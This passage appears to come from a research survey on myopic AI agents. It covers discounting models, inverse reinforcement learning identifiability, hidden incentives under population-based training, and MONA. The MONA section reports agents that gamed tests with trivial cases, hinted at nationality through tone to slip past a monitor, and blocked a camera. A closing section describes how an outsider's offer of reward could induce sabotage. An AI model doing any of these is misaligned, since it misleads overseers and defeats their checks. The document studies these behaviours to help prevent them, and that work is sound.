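An assistant that tried to help the patient agent by inferring its goals from its button presses would press the button for it, and the agent would lose 9 each time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer also needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't be learned from behaviour alone. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

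### Patient agents with poor foresight

Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent, which foresees rewards only through noisy simulations, looks like a hyperbolic discounter because it is trying to make its estimates as accurate as possible. As before, v is the variance of its prior guess and nt is the variance of the noise at delay t. If the agent multiplies a simulated reward by some number k, the average squared error of its estimate is

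(1 − k)²v + k²nt.

This is smallest when (1 − k)v = knt, so k = v/(v + nt), which is the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + αt) with α = n/v.

Other kinds of noise produce other weights. If the noise at delay t has variance N(t), the average weight is v/(v + N(t)), so one can work backwards from a list of weights to the noise that would produce it:

| Variance of the noise at delay t | Average weight at delay t | Looks like |
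|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no discounting |
| nt | 1/(1 + αt) | hyperbolic discounting |
| v(1/γᵗ − 1) | γᵗ | exponential discounting |
| 0 now, v at every later step | 1 now, then 1/2 | quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β = 0.5 and δ = 1 |
| 0 now, unlimited at every later step | 1 now, then 0 | absolute myopia |

All five agents are perfectly patient. Gabaix and Laibson consider the exponential case far-fetched, because the variance has to grow exponentially. They also imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a discount function to the agent's choices, assuming that the agent discounts known rewards. The scientist recovers 1/(1 + αt) exactly and can't tell from the fit that the agent doesn't discount.

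Limited thinking time can have the same effect. In another version of the model, a future event has N components, and simulating one component t steps ahead takes t units of effort. An agent with C units of effort can simulate C/t components, up to all N, and on average gives the event a weight of C/(Nt), up to 1. With 10 components and 20 units of effort, an event ten steps away gets a weight of 0.2. Doubling the effort doubles the weight to 0.4 without changing the agent's goal.

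The agent's behaviour resembles discounting only if it expects rewards to average zero. Suppose it expects an average of 1, and α = 0.1. Its average estimate for an event worth −1 is then 1 − 2/(1 + 0.1t), which is negative at first but positive beyond ten steps. An agent that discounts might care very little about a distant loss, but it would never treat it as a gain. No list of positive weights on the true rewards fits this behaviour, so an observer could tell that the agent wasn't discounting.

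### Whether such an agent would bind itself

The patient agent with noisy forecasts appears to reverse its preferences, as the hyperbolic agent did when choosing between 10 at time 10 and 15 at time 11. With α = 1, most such agents would choose the 15 if asked at time 0, but take the 10 if asked at time 10.

However, this agent has no reason to bind its later self, which has the same goal and better information. If it expects its forecasts to improve, it may even give something up to keep its options open. Suppose it can have a guaranteed 10, or a prize that is equally likely to be 0 or 18. If it has to choose now, it takes the 10. If it will learn what the prize is before choosing, it expects to get 18 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 14, so it would give up as much as 4 to put off the choice. When Gabaix and Laibson model longer sequences of choices, they assume that the agent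 acts as if its forecasts won't improve, so it neither wants commitment nor gives anything up for flexibility.

A naive hyperbolic agent doesn't pay for commitment either, because it expects to follow its plan. We therefore can't tell whether an agent is patient from its refusal to pay, but if it is willing to pay, that is evidence against explaining its behaviour by poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson note that people rarely buy commitment for its own sake, and that most experiments find only weak demand for it.

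Improving an agent's forecasts is a better test. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a similar task presented as foraging. In another experiment, people who had an extra hour to think before dividing work over time chose more patiently. Poor foresight seems to explain at least some apparent impatience, though Gabaix and Laibson don't claim it explains all of it.

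### Preferences over menus

Someone who pays to have an option taken away seems to be in conflict with her future self. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe her instead as having a single consistent preference over *menus*, the sets of options she will later choose from. Each option x has a value u(x), which is how much she would want it if it were the only one available, and a temptation v(x). A menu is worth

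max(u + v) − max v,

where each maximum is taken over the options on the menu. She chooses the option with the highest u + v, and she pays a cost if she resists a more tempting one.

Suppose she will choose between a reward of 10 immediately and 15 a step later, and u equals the size of the reward. The 10 has a temptation of 8 and the 15 has none, so a menu with only the 15 is worth 15. On a menu with both, u plus temptation is 18 for the 10 and 15 for the 15, so she takes the 10, and the menu is worth 18 − 8 = 10. Beforehand, she would give up as much as 5 to have the 10 removed. Her ranking of the menus is the same throughout, so she hasn't changed her mind.

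If the temptation is only 3, she waits for the 15, but resisting is unpleasant, so the menu is worth 15 − 3 = 12. She would therefore still give up as much as 3 to remove an option she would never take. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent wouldn't, because it removes an option only to stop its later self from choosing it.

This redescription makes the agent consistent by having it care about the options it doesn't take as well as what it gets. But it doesn't fit every behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms imply that combining two menus never produces a menu better than both. The agent with the uncertain prize violates this, because it values a menu with only the certain 10 at 10 and a menu with only the prize at 9, but a menu with both at 14. So an observer can find evidence against the theory.

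### An ordinary objective for a myopic process

The LessWrong user tailcalled found a way to turn some myopic processes into ordinary optimisation. In tailcalled's *Transforming myopic optimization to ordinary optimization* (2021), L(x, y) is the loss when the agent chooses x and the part of the world it ignores has adjusted to y. The agent repeatedly picks the x with the lowest loss for the present y, and then the world adjusts to that x. This settles only at an x that is already the best response to itself. To find such points, tailcalled defines

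L\*(x) = L(x, x) − minₘ L(m, x).

L\* is how much the agent could gain by changing its choice if the world stayed as it was. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the points where the process can settle. Minimising L\* is therefore an ordinary objective whose solutions are those points, provided any exist.

For the button, let x be the probability of pressing now and y the probability that the agent pressed at the previous step. The loss is L(x, y) = −x + 10y. If the two probabilities are equal, the loss is L(x, x) = 9x, and the lowest loss the agent could get by changing only its present choice is −1 + 10x. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the later loss, 10x, and leaves 1 − x, which is lowest when the agent always presses.

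For the bank forecast with a log score, L\* is 0 at the accurate forecast of 0.5 and about 0.07 at 0.96, even though 0.96 gets a better score. In the version with accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, L\* is 0 at all three. But repeated updating reaches 0.6 only if it starts there, so L\* doesn't show where the process ends. The post also warns that the myopic process may never settle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply keeps changing. A designer often can't calculate L\*, because the ignored part is the real world's reaction.

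An agent that tried to minimise L\* could behave quite differently from the original. Suppose customers start a run with probability 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is then accurate, so L\* is positive everywhere. An agent minimising L\* could lower it by persuading customers to ignore the forecast, but a stop-gradient forecaster has no reason to do that. L\* correctly locates the resting points of a myopic process, but it is not the objective of that process.

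### Six agents that press the button

A stated goal is informative if we fix it first and then use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations. The universal myopic goal isn't informative in this sense. If we assign utilities only after seeing each action, we can't predict anything. If we keep the old utilities in a new situation, we have to predict that the agent won't react to changed consequences, which is wrong for any agent that plans.

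Suppose the button works only once, on a known day. Pressing brings +1 and then −10 at the next step, as usual. The six agents below all press it. Both hyperbolic agents have k = 10, so they discount the loss of 10 to 0.91. The agent with noisy forecasts has α = 10, and the table gives its average behaviour.

| Agent | The loss rises to 1,000 | The loss moves to the same step as the gain | The agent searches further or forecasts better | Five steps earlier, someone offers to remove the button for 0.1 |
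|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely myopic, searches fully | presses | refrains | presses | declines |
| Patient, searches one step | presses | refrains | refrains | declines |
| Patient, noisy forecasts | refrains | refrains | refrains | declines |
| Naive hyperbolic | refrains | refrains | presses | declines |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | refrains | refrains | presses | accepts |
| Values pressing for its own sake | presses | presses | presses | declines |

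The sophisticated agent accepts because, five steps ahead, it values the coming press at 1/51 − 10/61, or about −0.14. The naive agent also values the press negatively at that point, but it expects not to press anyway.

No single test separates all six agents, but each agent has a different pattern of results across the four tests. "Maximise the next reward" is a short goal that correctly predicts the whole first row if we also assume the agent foresees everything. The first two agents have different goals, and only the test with more search distinguishes them. A claim about an agent's goal therefore has to come with a claim about its planner.

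Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since every pattern in the table would fit some contrived planner. The tests can identify an agent only if it is on a list we drew up beforehand.

### Recovering the reward

If we assume a particular planner, we can calculate how much behaviour reveals about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. If one action is worth d more than another, the agent is e^(d/λ) times as likely to choose it, where λ measures how random its choices are. They prove that for any such policy and any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, infinitely many reward functions make the policy optimal, because one can assign any long-run value to each state and then find a reward function to match.

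Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and λ = 8 can use the ordinary button at every step. Pressing is worth 1 − 9 = −8 compared with refraining, so the agent is e⁻¹ times as likely to press as to refrain, and presses about 27 per cent of the time. An absolutely myopic agent that gets a reward of −8 for pressing, and no later loss, behaves the same way. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume that the agent is myopic, and so would infer a reward of −8 for pressing from the first agent's behaviour.

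Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. With γ = 0.5, pressing is worth 1 − 5 = −4. If g is the immediate gain and l the reward at the next step, then

g + 0.9l = −8 and g + 0.5l = −4,

so l = −10 and g = 1. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are usually enough to determine the whole reward function, apart from an added constant that never affects choices. The observer has to know both discount factors, though, and also that the agents share the same rewards. An overseer can seldom be sure of either with an AI system.

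Changing the environment is often easier. If the loss follows a press only half the time, pressing is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 to the agent with γ = 0.9, but still −8 to the myopic one. If the agent discounts exponentially, an observer who doesn't know γ can find it by delaying the loss one more step. Pressing is then worth 1 − 8.1 = −7.1, so the weighted loss has fallen from 9 to 8.1 and γ must be 0.9. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose how actions change the environment needs only a few experiments to learn as much about the rewards as behaviour can reveal.

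Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the analysis to hyperbolic and other weights. They treat limited planning as another discount function, so their models don't separate a short search from a short goal. They prove that in nearly any environment made up of episodes, one agent's behaviour doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to predict an agent that has the same rewards but weights the next step differently. In the button example, a gain of 1 followed by a loss of 10 leads to the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 as an immediate loss of 8. At γ = 0, an agent facing the first pair of rewards will usually press, and one facing the immediate loss will usually refrain. So an overseer who has watched a short-sighted system for years may still be unable to predict what a more patient successor with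 the same goals would do.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show exactly when two discount factors are enough in a single environment. The actions must have sufficiently different consequences, as they do in the button example. Assuming that the reward depends on only a few known features also helps, and is a mathematical version of asking for a short goal. Sometimes an observer can predict good behaviour in a new environment without knowing the exact rewards.

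But Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough if the environment contains something, such as the weather, that develops independently of everything else, including the agents' actions. An agent may get a reward for sunny days, but this never affects its choices because none of them makes a day sunnier. Similarly, if nobody has yet read a forecaster's predictions, its record can't show whether it would ignore or exploit its influence on readers.

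## What training produces and what tests can show

Someone who trains a system knows more about it than its choices alone can show, because the training procedure determines which behaviour is reinforced. Demski therefore asked, for each kind of myopia, whether one could design a training procedure that produces it. He compared this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce the result the designer wants.

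### Why gradient descent doesn't reward making later questions easier

*Partial Agency* argues that ordinary training of a predictor already discourages one kind of farsightedness. Suppose a neural network answers a series of questions, and its answer to the first can change the second. Let the parameter a control how much the network spoils its first answer to make the second question easier. Each unit of a adds 0.1 to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on the first question and subtracts 1 from the loss on the second, so it lowers the total loss by 0.9.

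Gradient descent still lowers a. A smaller a would have given a better answer to the first question, so the gradient from that question pushes a down. For the second question, training takes the question as given and calculates how each parameter affected the answer. Because a affected that answer only through the question, its gradient there is zero. Training credits the good second answer to the parts of the network that produced it.

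Demski allows for an exception in which the same parts happen to both make the second question easier and answer it. The credit for the answer could then outweigh the loss on the first question. But any other part that can give the easy answer will receive some of the credit without having helped to make the question easier, and Demski compares such parts to parasites. The manipulative parts may then gain less on the second question than they lose on the first, while parts that answer the first question properly grow stronger.

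Reinforcement learning doesn't normally have this protection, because it credits an action with the rewards that come after it. With γ = 0.9, it would credit each unit of *a* with −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = +0.8, so training would increase *a*.

Two of the bank forecasters differ in their training in the same way. If gradient descent treats each recorded outcome as fixed, the newspaper's system moves towards the stop-gradient forecast of 0.5. If training instead reinforces whichever announcements score well, the system ends up near 0.96 or 0.04. A designer can therefore get this kind of myopia by choosing the algorithm, without changing the score.

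Demski allowed that gradient descent might produce farsighted systems. A network might come to contain a planner. Gradient descent would then assign most of the credit to the planner, because few other parts of the network would have the information needed to benefit from its strategy. Since myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition, the planner could aim at later results even if it had never manipulated a question in training.

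### Evolution, and a withdrawn claim

In the discussion of Demski's definitions, a commenter argued that evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of models, copy those that score well and discard those that score badly, would be less likely than gradient descent to produce absolute myopia. In the commenter's example, the labels in round 1 are random, so no model can beat chance, but models with a large value of one parameter make predictions that make round 2 easier. The commenter expected these models to do better in round 2 and selection to favour larger values of the parameter as a result.

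A commenter claimed that evolutionary algorithms produce non-myopic behaviour by default, and gave an example in which models that made the round 2 examples easier would do better. Demski asked why they would do better than other models. If every model faces the same round 2, every model benefits from the easier examples, including those that did nothing to bring them about. The commenter agreed that the example was wrong and withdrew the claim.

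Demski's wider point was that evolutionary algorithms also need a rule for which code to credit for a good result. The simple rule is to credit whatever code was running when the result occurred, which is itself a myopic assumption.

However, his answer to the example depends on the models sharing an environment. If each model has its own environment, a model that makes its future easier is the only one to benefit from the change, and selection can favour it.

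### Demski's conjecture

Demski conjectured that no system can learn to take every Pareto improvement, and so reach full agency, mainly because he saw learning as "basically episodic", with a learner having to try similar things repeatedly and get feedback on each attempt. Even reinforcement learning without explicit episodes usually assumes that the agent can return to a familiar state after any mistake, and discounts the distant future until it hardly matters. Demski regards both assumptions as soft boundaries between episodes. He also expected a negative result because researchers in mechanism design have repeatedly proved that a designer can't get every desirable property at once.

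He also had a reason to doubt the conjecture. A dynamically inconsistent system will often do better by its own standards if it makes itself more consistent. If systems that are close enough to full agency tend to reach it on their own, training would only have to bring them close.

One objection was that an evolutionary search, given enough time, should find a model that takes every Pareto improvement. Demski replied that any global search can find the best solution to a problem with a fixed score, if the designer can run each candidate and start again. His conjecture is about a system that must learn while acting in a world that nobody can reset. He admitted that it was still vague because he hadn't said exactly what learning to take every improvement means, and no experiment could refute it in that form.

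### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Experiments can test whether a supposedly myopic algorithm gives up reward now for reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed such a test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They worried that a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner wouldn't come to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

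In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is like pressing the button, but with smaller effects. It increases the agent's reward by 0.5 now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

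An agent can pass this test without being absolutely myopic. Exponential discounters with γ below 0.5 and hyperbolic discounters with k above 1 also defect, so the test can't distinguish γ = 0 from γ = 0.4. It does detect an agent with a two-step window, which would cooperate because it counts the next step's loss in full.

The basic algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple form of policy-gradient training, and with γ = 0 it almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, judging each by its reward at the last of those steps, and randomly varies their learning rates. The rewards were the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate, especially when T was small.

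Cooperation is easy to explain when T is above 1. Each learner has its own copy of the environment, so a learner that cooperates during the interval is itself better off at the end, and selection favours it. But cooperation also appeared when T was 1 and each comparison covered only one step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one, A, switches to defecting. They follow the example for two steps and say that the cycle repeats. Their reward table implies that defection then dies out, if one learner is replaced after each step and no other learning takes place:

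| Step | A's reward | B's reward | Reward of each of the others | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | B becomes a defector |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A gets a copy of B, so nothing changes |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | A gets a copy of a cooperator, so nothing changes |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | B becomes a cooperator |

A defector does well for only one step, because its previous defection lowers its reward from then on. Selection compares only immediate rewards, but once a learner has kept the same policy for a while, those rewards already include the effects of that policy. Selection therefore has the same effect as the superrational reasoning in *Open Problems with Myopia*, without doing any reasoning.

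### Cooperation without foresight

In further experiments, Krueger and colleagues tested whether cooperation came from a longer time horizon or from exploiting the correlation between successive actions. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the sum of the last T rewards, which has a longer time horizon but doesn't exploit that correlation. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1.

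Q-learning with γ = 0 does the opposite. It has no outer loop and keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average, but picks at random a tenth of the time. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected at the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would learn to defect.

But the agent tends to make the same choice many times in a row. Suppose it cooperated 95 per cent of the time in one half of its history and defected 95 per cent of the time in the other. Most of its cooperation then followed cooperation, and most of its defection followed defection. Its average reward is about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so it cooperates, even though defecting would bring 0.5 more at every step.

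The pattern can sustain itself. While the agent cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 0.5 and raise the average for defecting. When that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect, soon gets −0.5 repeatedly, and returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed the test, both averages hovered around −0.07, and the agent typically cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In the runs that passed, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

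The agent failed to learn to defect in only 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had favoured cooperation at the start by fixing the agent's first state as "cooperated" and giving it one memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without this, it always learned to defect. The failures persisted when they lengthened the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, so slow learning alone does not explain them.

Nothing in the Q-learning agent represents the next step's reward, though an overseer who saw only the cooperation might conclude that the agent cared about the next step. Passing or failing a test therefore doesn't show whether an agent's goal is absolutely myopic or farsighted.

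### Making others collect the benefit

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through one another's environments. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to a rival, the next learner in that environment. The commenter withdrew the claim about evolution because of the same situation, in which models that hadn't helped to make a round easier still benefited from it. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic algorithm, and no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases.

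A second test used prediction instead of reinforcement learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but removes the first number's whole variance from the error one step later. As Demski's argument implies, learners trained with gradient descent alone did not exploit this. Adding population-based training often led learners to exploit it, and swapping again largely prevented this.

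Context swapping didn't help in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see use the service less. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made its audience change faster. Usually, a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the environments became different from each other, so a learner moving into a new one faced different users.

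The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how far real recommenders change their audiences. At any given accuracy above 60 per cent, though, the recommenders with population-based training had changed their users more than the others had, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the extra change.

### MONA

Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep a short-sighted learner from becoming farsighted by accident. *MONA* begins with a system that could plan over many steps and limits what training reinforces. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind. (Farquhar had earlier worked on path-specific objectives with Carey and Everitt.)

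The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers wouldn't want and that takes at least two steps to carry out. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces actions that raise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode. MONA reinforces actions that raise only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

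With the original button, an overseer who foresees the later loss gives pressing an approval of −10, which brings the total to −9, so the agent learns not to press. If the overseer doesn't know about the loss, the total is +1 and the agent learns to press. An agent trained this way therefore takes later consequences into account only if its overseer foresees them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that, in a causal model of this objective, the agent has an incentive to control the present step's state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It may still have a reason to manipulate the overseer's approval within the step, but it has no reason to prepare a manipulation that would take effect later.

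### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, it was prompted to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

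After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned the list unchanged. This passed every test and was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list, which reduced the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, its code returned a constant instead.

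The agent trained with MONA was rewarded for its tests and its code in the same way as the ordinary agent, but training didn't credit its tests with the reward for the code. It kept writing varied tests, and its code for the sorting problem sorted the list. On average over ten training runs, it earned a lower reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

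The second experiment concerned loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

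The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of a possible 1. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, a woman earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when she was English, it warned that her margin was extremely low. Changing only the nationality in other applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

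These two experiments have only two steps per episode, so an agent that counts rewards over the whole episode and one with a two-step window would count the same rewards. The experiments therefore can't distinguish between them.

The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and earn 2, minus the step penalties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the approval was noisy or absent, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

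In the grid experiment, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as the designers wanted. This shows that an agent trained with a short horizon can follow good advice without discovering the hack, but it doesn't show that overseers can give such advice in realistic tasks. MONA also trained the hack out of an agent that began by always blocking the camera.

Training with a long horizon doesn't always produce a farsighted strategy. In a fourth environment, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but eventually settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

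### What approval does to the label

MONA imposes absolute myopia, but the immediate reward includes approval based on a forecast of later results, so the agent's behaviour can be as farsighted as that forecast. If the approval for each action equals the value of the best possible future after it, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the whole episode.

This is the construction that worried Demski, in which an agent's only goal is to output the action with the highest expected total reward. In MONA, however, the designer can see where the number comes from. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a range of sources, which includes these:

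- The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer complete the task personally.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
- The overseer consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, whose reasons the overseer may not understand.
- The overseer carries on from the action in a simulator, or in the real environment, and bases approval on the result.
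- The overseer lets the agent finish the real task and gives it the final reward as approval.

The last of these is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. All five satisfy the formula rᵢ + aᵢ, so satisfying it isn't enough to show that an agent is myopic in any useful sense.

Another version of the loan experiment confirmed this. It set the approval for each summary by giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring that copy's loan decision. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the tone of its summary influenced the fixed copy. Its weights were as short-sighted as before, but the present reward again depended on the later result.

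MONA's restriction on channels of influence is therefore as important as its restriction on time. An action's real consequences can affect its reward within the step, but later consequences can affect it only through the overseer's expectations. This resembles Hubinger's condition that an output's value shouldn't depend on its consequences, but MONA applies the condition to the reward in training, not to the trained model's reasoning. A model that acquired long-term goals some other way could still pursue them.

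### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't normally discover a strategy whose value the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the value of taking it and then following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

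For this reason, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could usually notice and correct. They intended it for more capable systems. They imagine that an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware. If a scanner penalises malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't reinforce this, since compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

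MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge. They can also use a longer horizon, a moving window in which the agent counts its next few rewards and then an approval for whatever remains. The results don't always fall between those of a one-step horizon and a full horizon. In one of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' examples, an agent with a one-step horizon gets a total of 91, while one with a two-step horizon gets −91.

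About three months after publication, the researchers added that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one run of the loan experiment, so that the agent earned *more* for mentioning nationality. The agent still hinted at nationality through its tone instead of stating it, so pressure from the monitor wasn't needed to produce the hidden signal. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality.

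### Planning within a text

Each "step" in MONA's language-model experiments was a whole piece of writing, up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The model could therefore choose its first sentence to suit its last without looking beyond the current step. Evidence that a language model plans ahead within an answer, such as by choosing a word so that a later line will rhyme, does not rule out absolute myopia across answers.

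Training on ordinary text can also produce this kind of planning. A language model first learns by predicting each token of a text that people have already written. It can use its internal calculations at one token when it predicts later ones, and gradients flow back through those calculations. If a calculation adds 0.1 to the loss on the next token but takes 1 off the loss on a later one, training strengthens it. With the same numbers, training had the opposite effect on the parameter a, because a's influence ran through a change in the data, where the gradient could not follow it, instead of through the network's own calculations.

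When a model is trained to predict fixed text, its predictions have no influence on the text that follows. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises steering a text towards something easier to predict, and good performance on fixed text can't show whether the model would steer text that it writes itself. When developers use reinforcement learning on answers the model has written, its early words do influence the later ones. If the reward comes at the end of an answer, training credits the early words with a result that they helped to bring about.

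At least three claims about a language model are easy to confuse: that it prepares internally for later words, that it chooses words for their effect on the rest of the answer, and that it chooses answers for their effect on later conversations. A rhyming test could provide evidence for the first two, but only the third involves looking beyond the current answer.

### Looking for myopia inside a model

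One common tool for the kind of inspection Hubinger had in mind is a steering vector. Researchers collect some texts that show a concept and some that don't, and record the activity of one component of the model on each. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activities on the two sets, the vector is

μ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The inner product of μ with the activity on a new text then measures how strongly the text shows the concept. Adding a multiple of μ to the activity while the model writes should make its output show more of the concept.

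Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that adding a vector that detects a concept can make a model's output show less of that concept. They tested five concepts, including myopia, on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In Olmo, for example, some vectors that were good at detecting myopic text made the output less myopic when added.

Adding αμ, with α positive, always raises the component's own score for the concept by α times the squared length of μ. But Torop and colleagues found that the inverted vectors lowered the scores of later components that also detect the concept, whereas ordinary vectors raised them. They used this difference to decide when to subtract a vector instead of adding it. This correction improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent. They consider the pattern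 a useful symptom of the reversed effect, but not an explanation for it.

The result means that an overseer who finds a direction that detects myopia still doesn't know how that direction affects the model. Steering the model can test this, but the test is only as specific as the example texts used to make the vector. If the examples labelled myopic mix a preference for early rewards with a failure to foresee later ones, the vector will mix them too. A change in the output shows only that the model has written something more or less short-sighted, not which rewards, if any, it pursues.

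### Models that want reward

Training could also produce a model whose goal is reward itself. The usual example is a model that aims for high reward in the current episode, the same objective Cohen and colleagues gave BoMAI. But training might instead produce a model that aims for strong reinforcement of its present action, or for deployment by its developers.

These goals can be hard to distinguish in ordinary training, where an action's reinforcement normally includes the later rewards credited to it. A model that wants its present action reinforced will then set up a hack that earns reward later in the episode, and so will a model that wants a high reward for the whole episode. Under MONA, reinforcement depends only on the present step, so only the second model still has a reason to set up the hack. "Maximise the reinforcement of this action" is therefore a myopic goal under MONA but a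 more farsighted one in ordinary training. Under either algorithm, a model that wants to be deployed will do whatever it thinks will get it deployed.

A model that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to respond if someone promises it reward in a later one. But it might respond to a promise to go back later and change the reward recorded for *this* episode. That depends on whether it wants the reward recorded when the episode ends or the final value after any later changes, and the two would have been the same throughout training.

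An outsider might also run many copies of the model in situations that look identical to its real one. Suppose the developers give a reward of 1 for honest work, and the outsider gives the copies a reward of 9 for sabotage and nothing for honest work. If the model thinks it is one of the outsider's copies with probability p, its expected reward is 9p for sabotage and 1 − p for honest work, so it prefers sabotage when p is above 10 per cent. Even absolute myopia does not protect against this, because both rewards are immediate.

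A tester could make such offers, but if the model responds, the tester still has to find out why. Delaying the reward further should weaken the response of a model that discounts later rewards, but not the response of one that thinks the reward may belong to its present episode. Giving the model evidence that it is not one of the outsider's copies should remove only the response that depends on that possibility. This test works only if the model believes the evidence, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may not.
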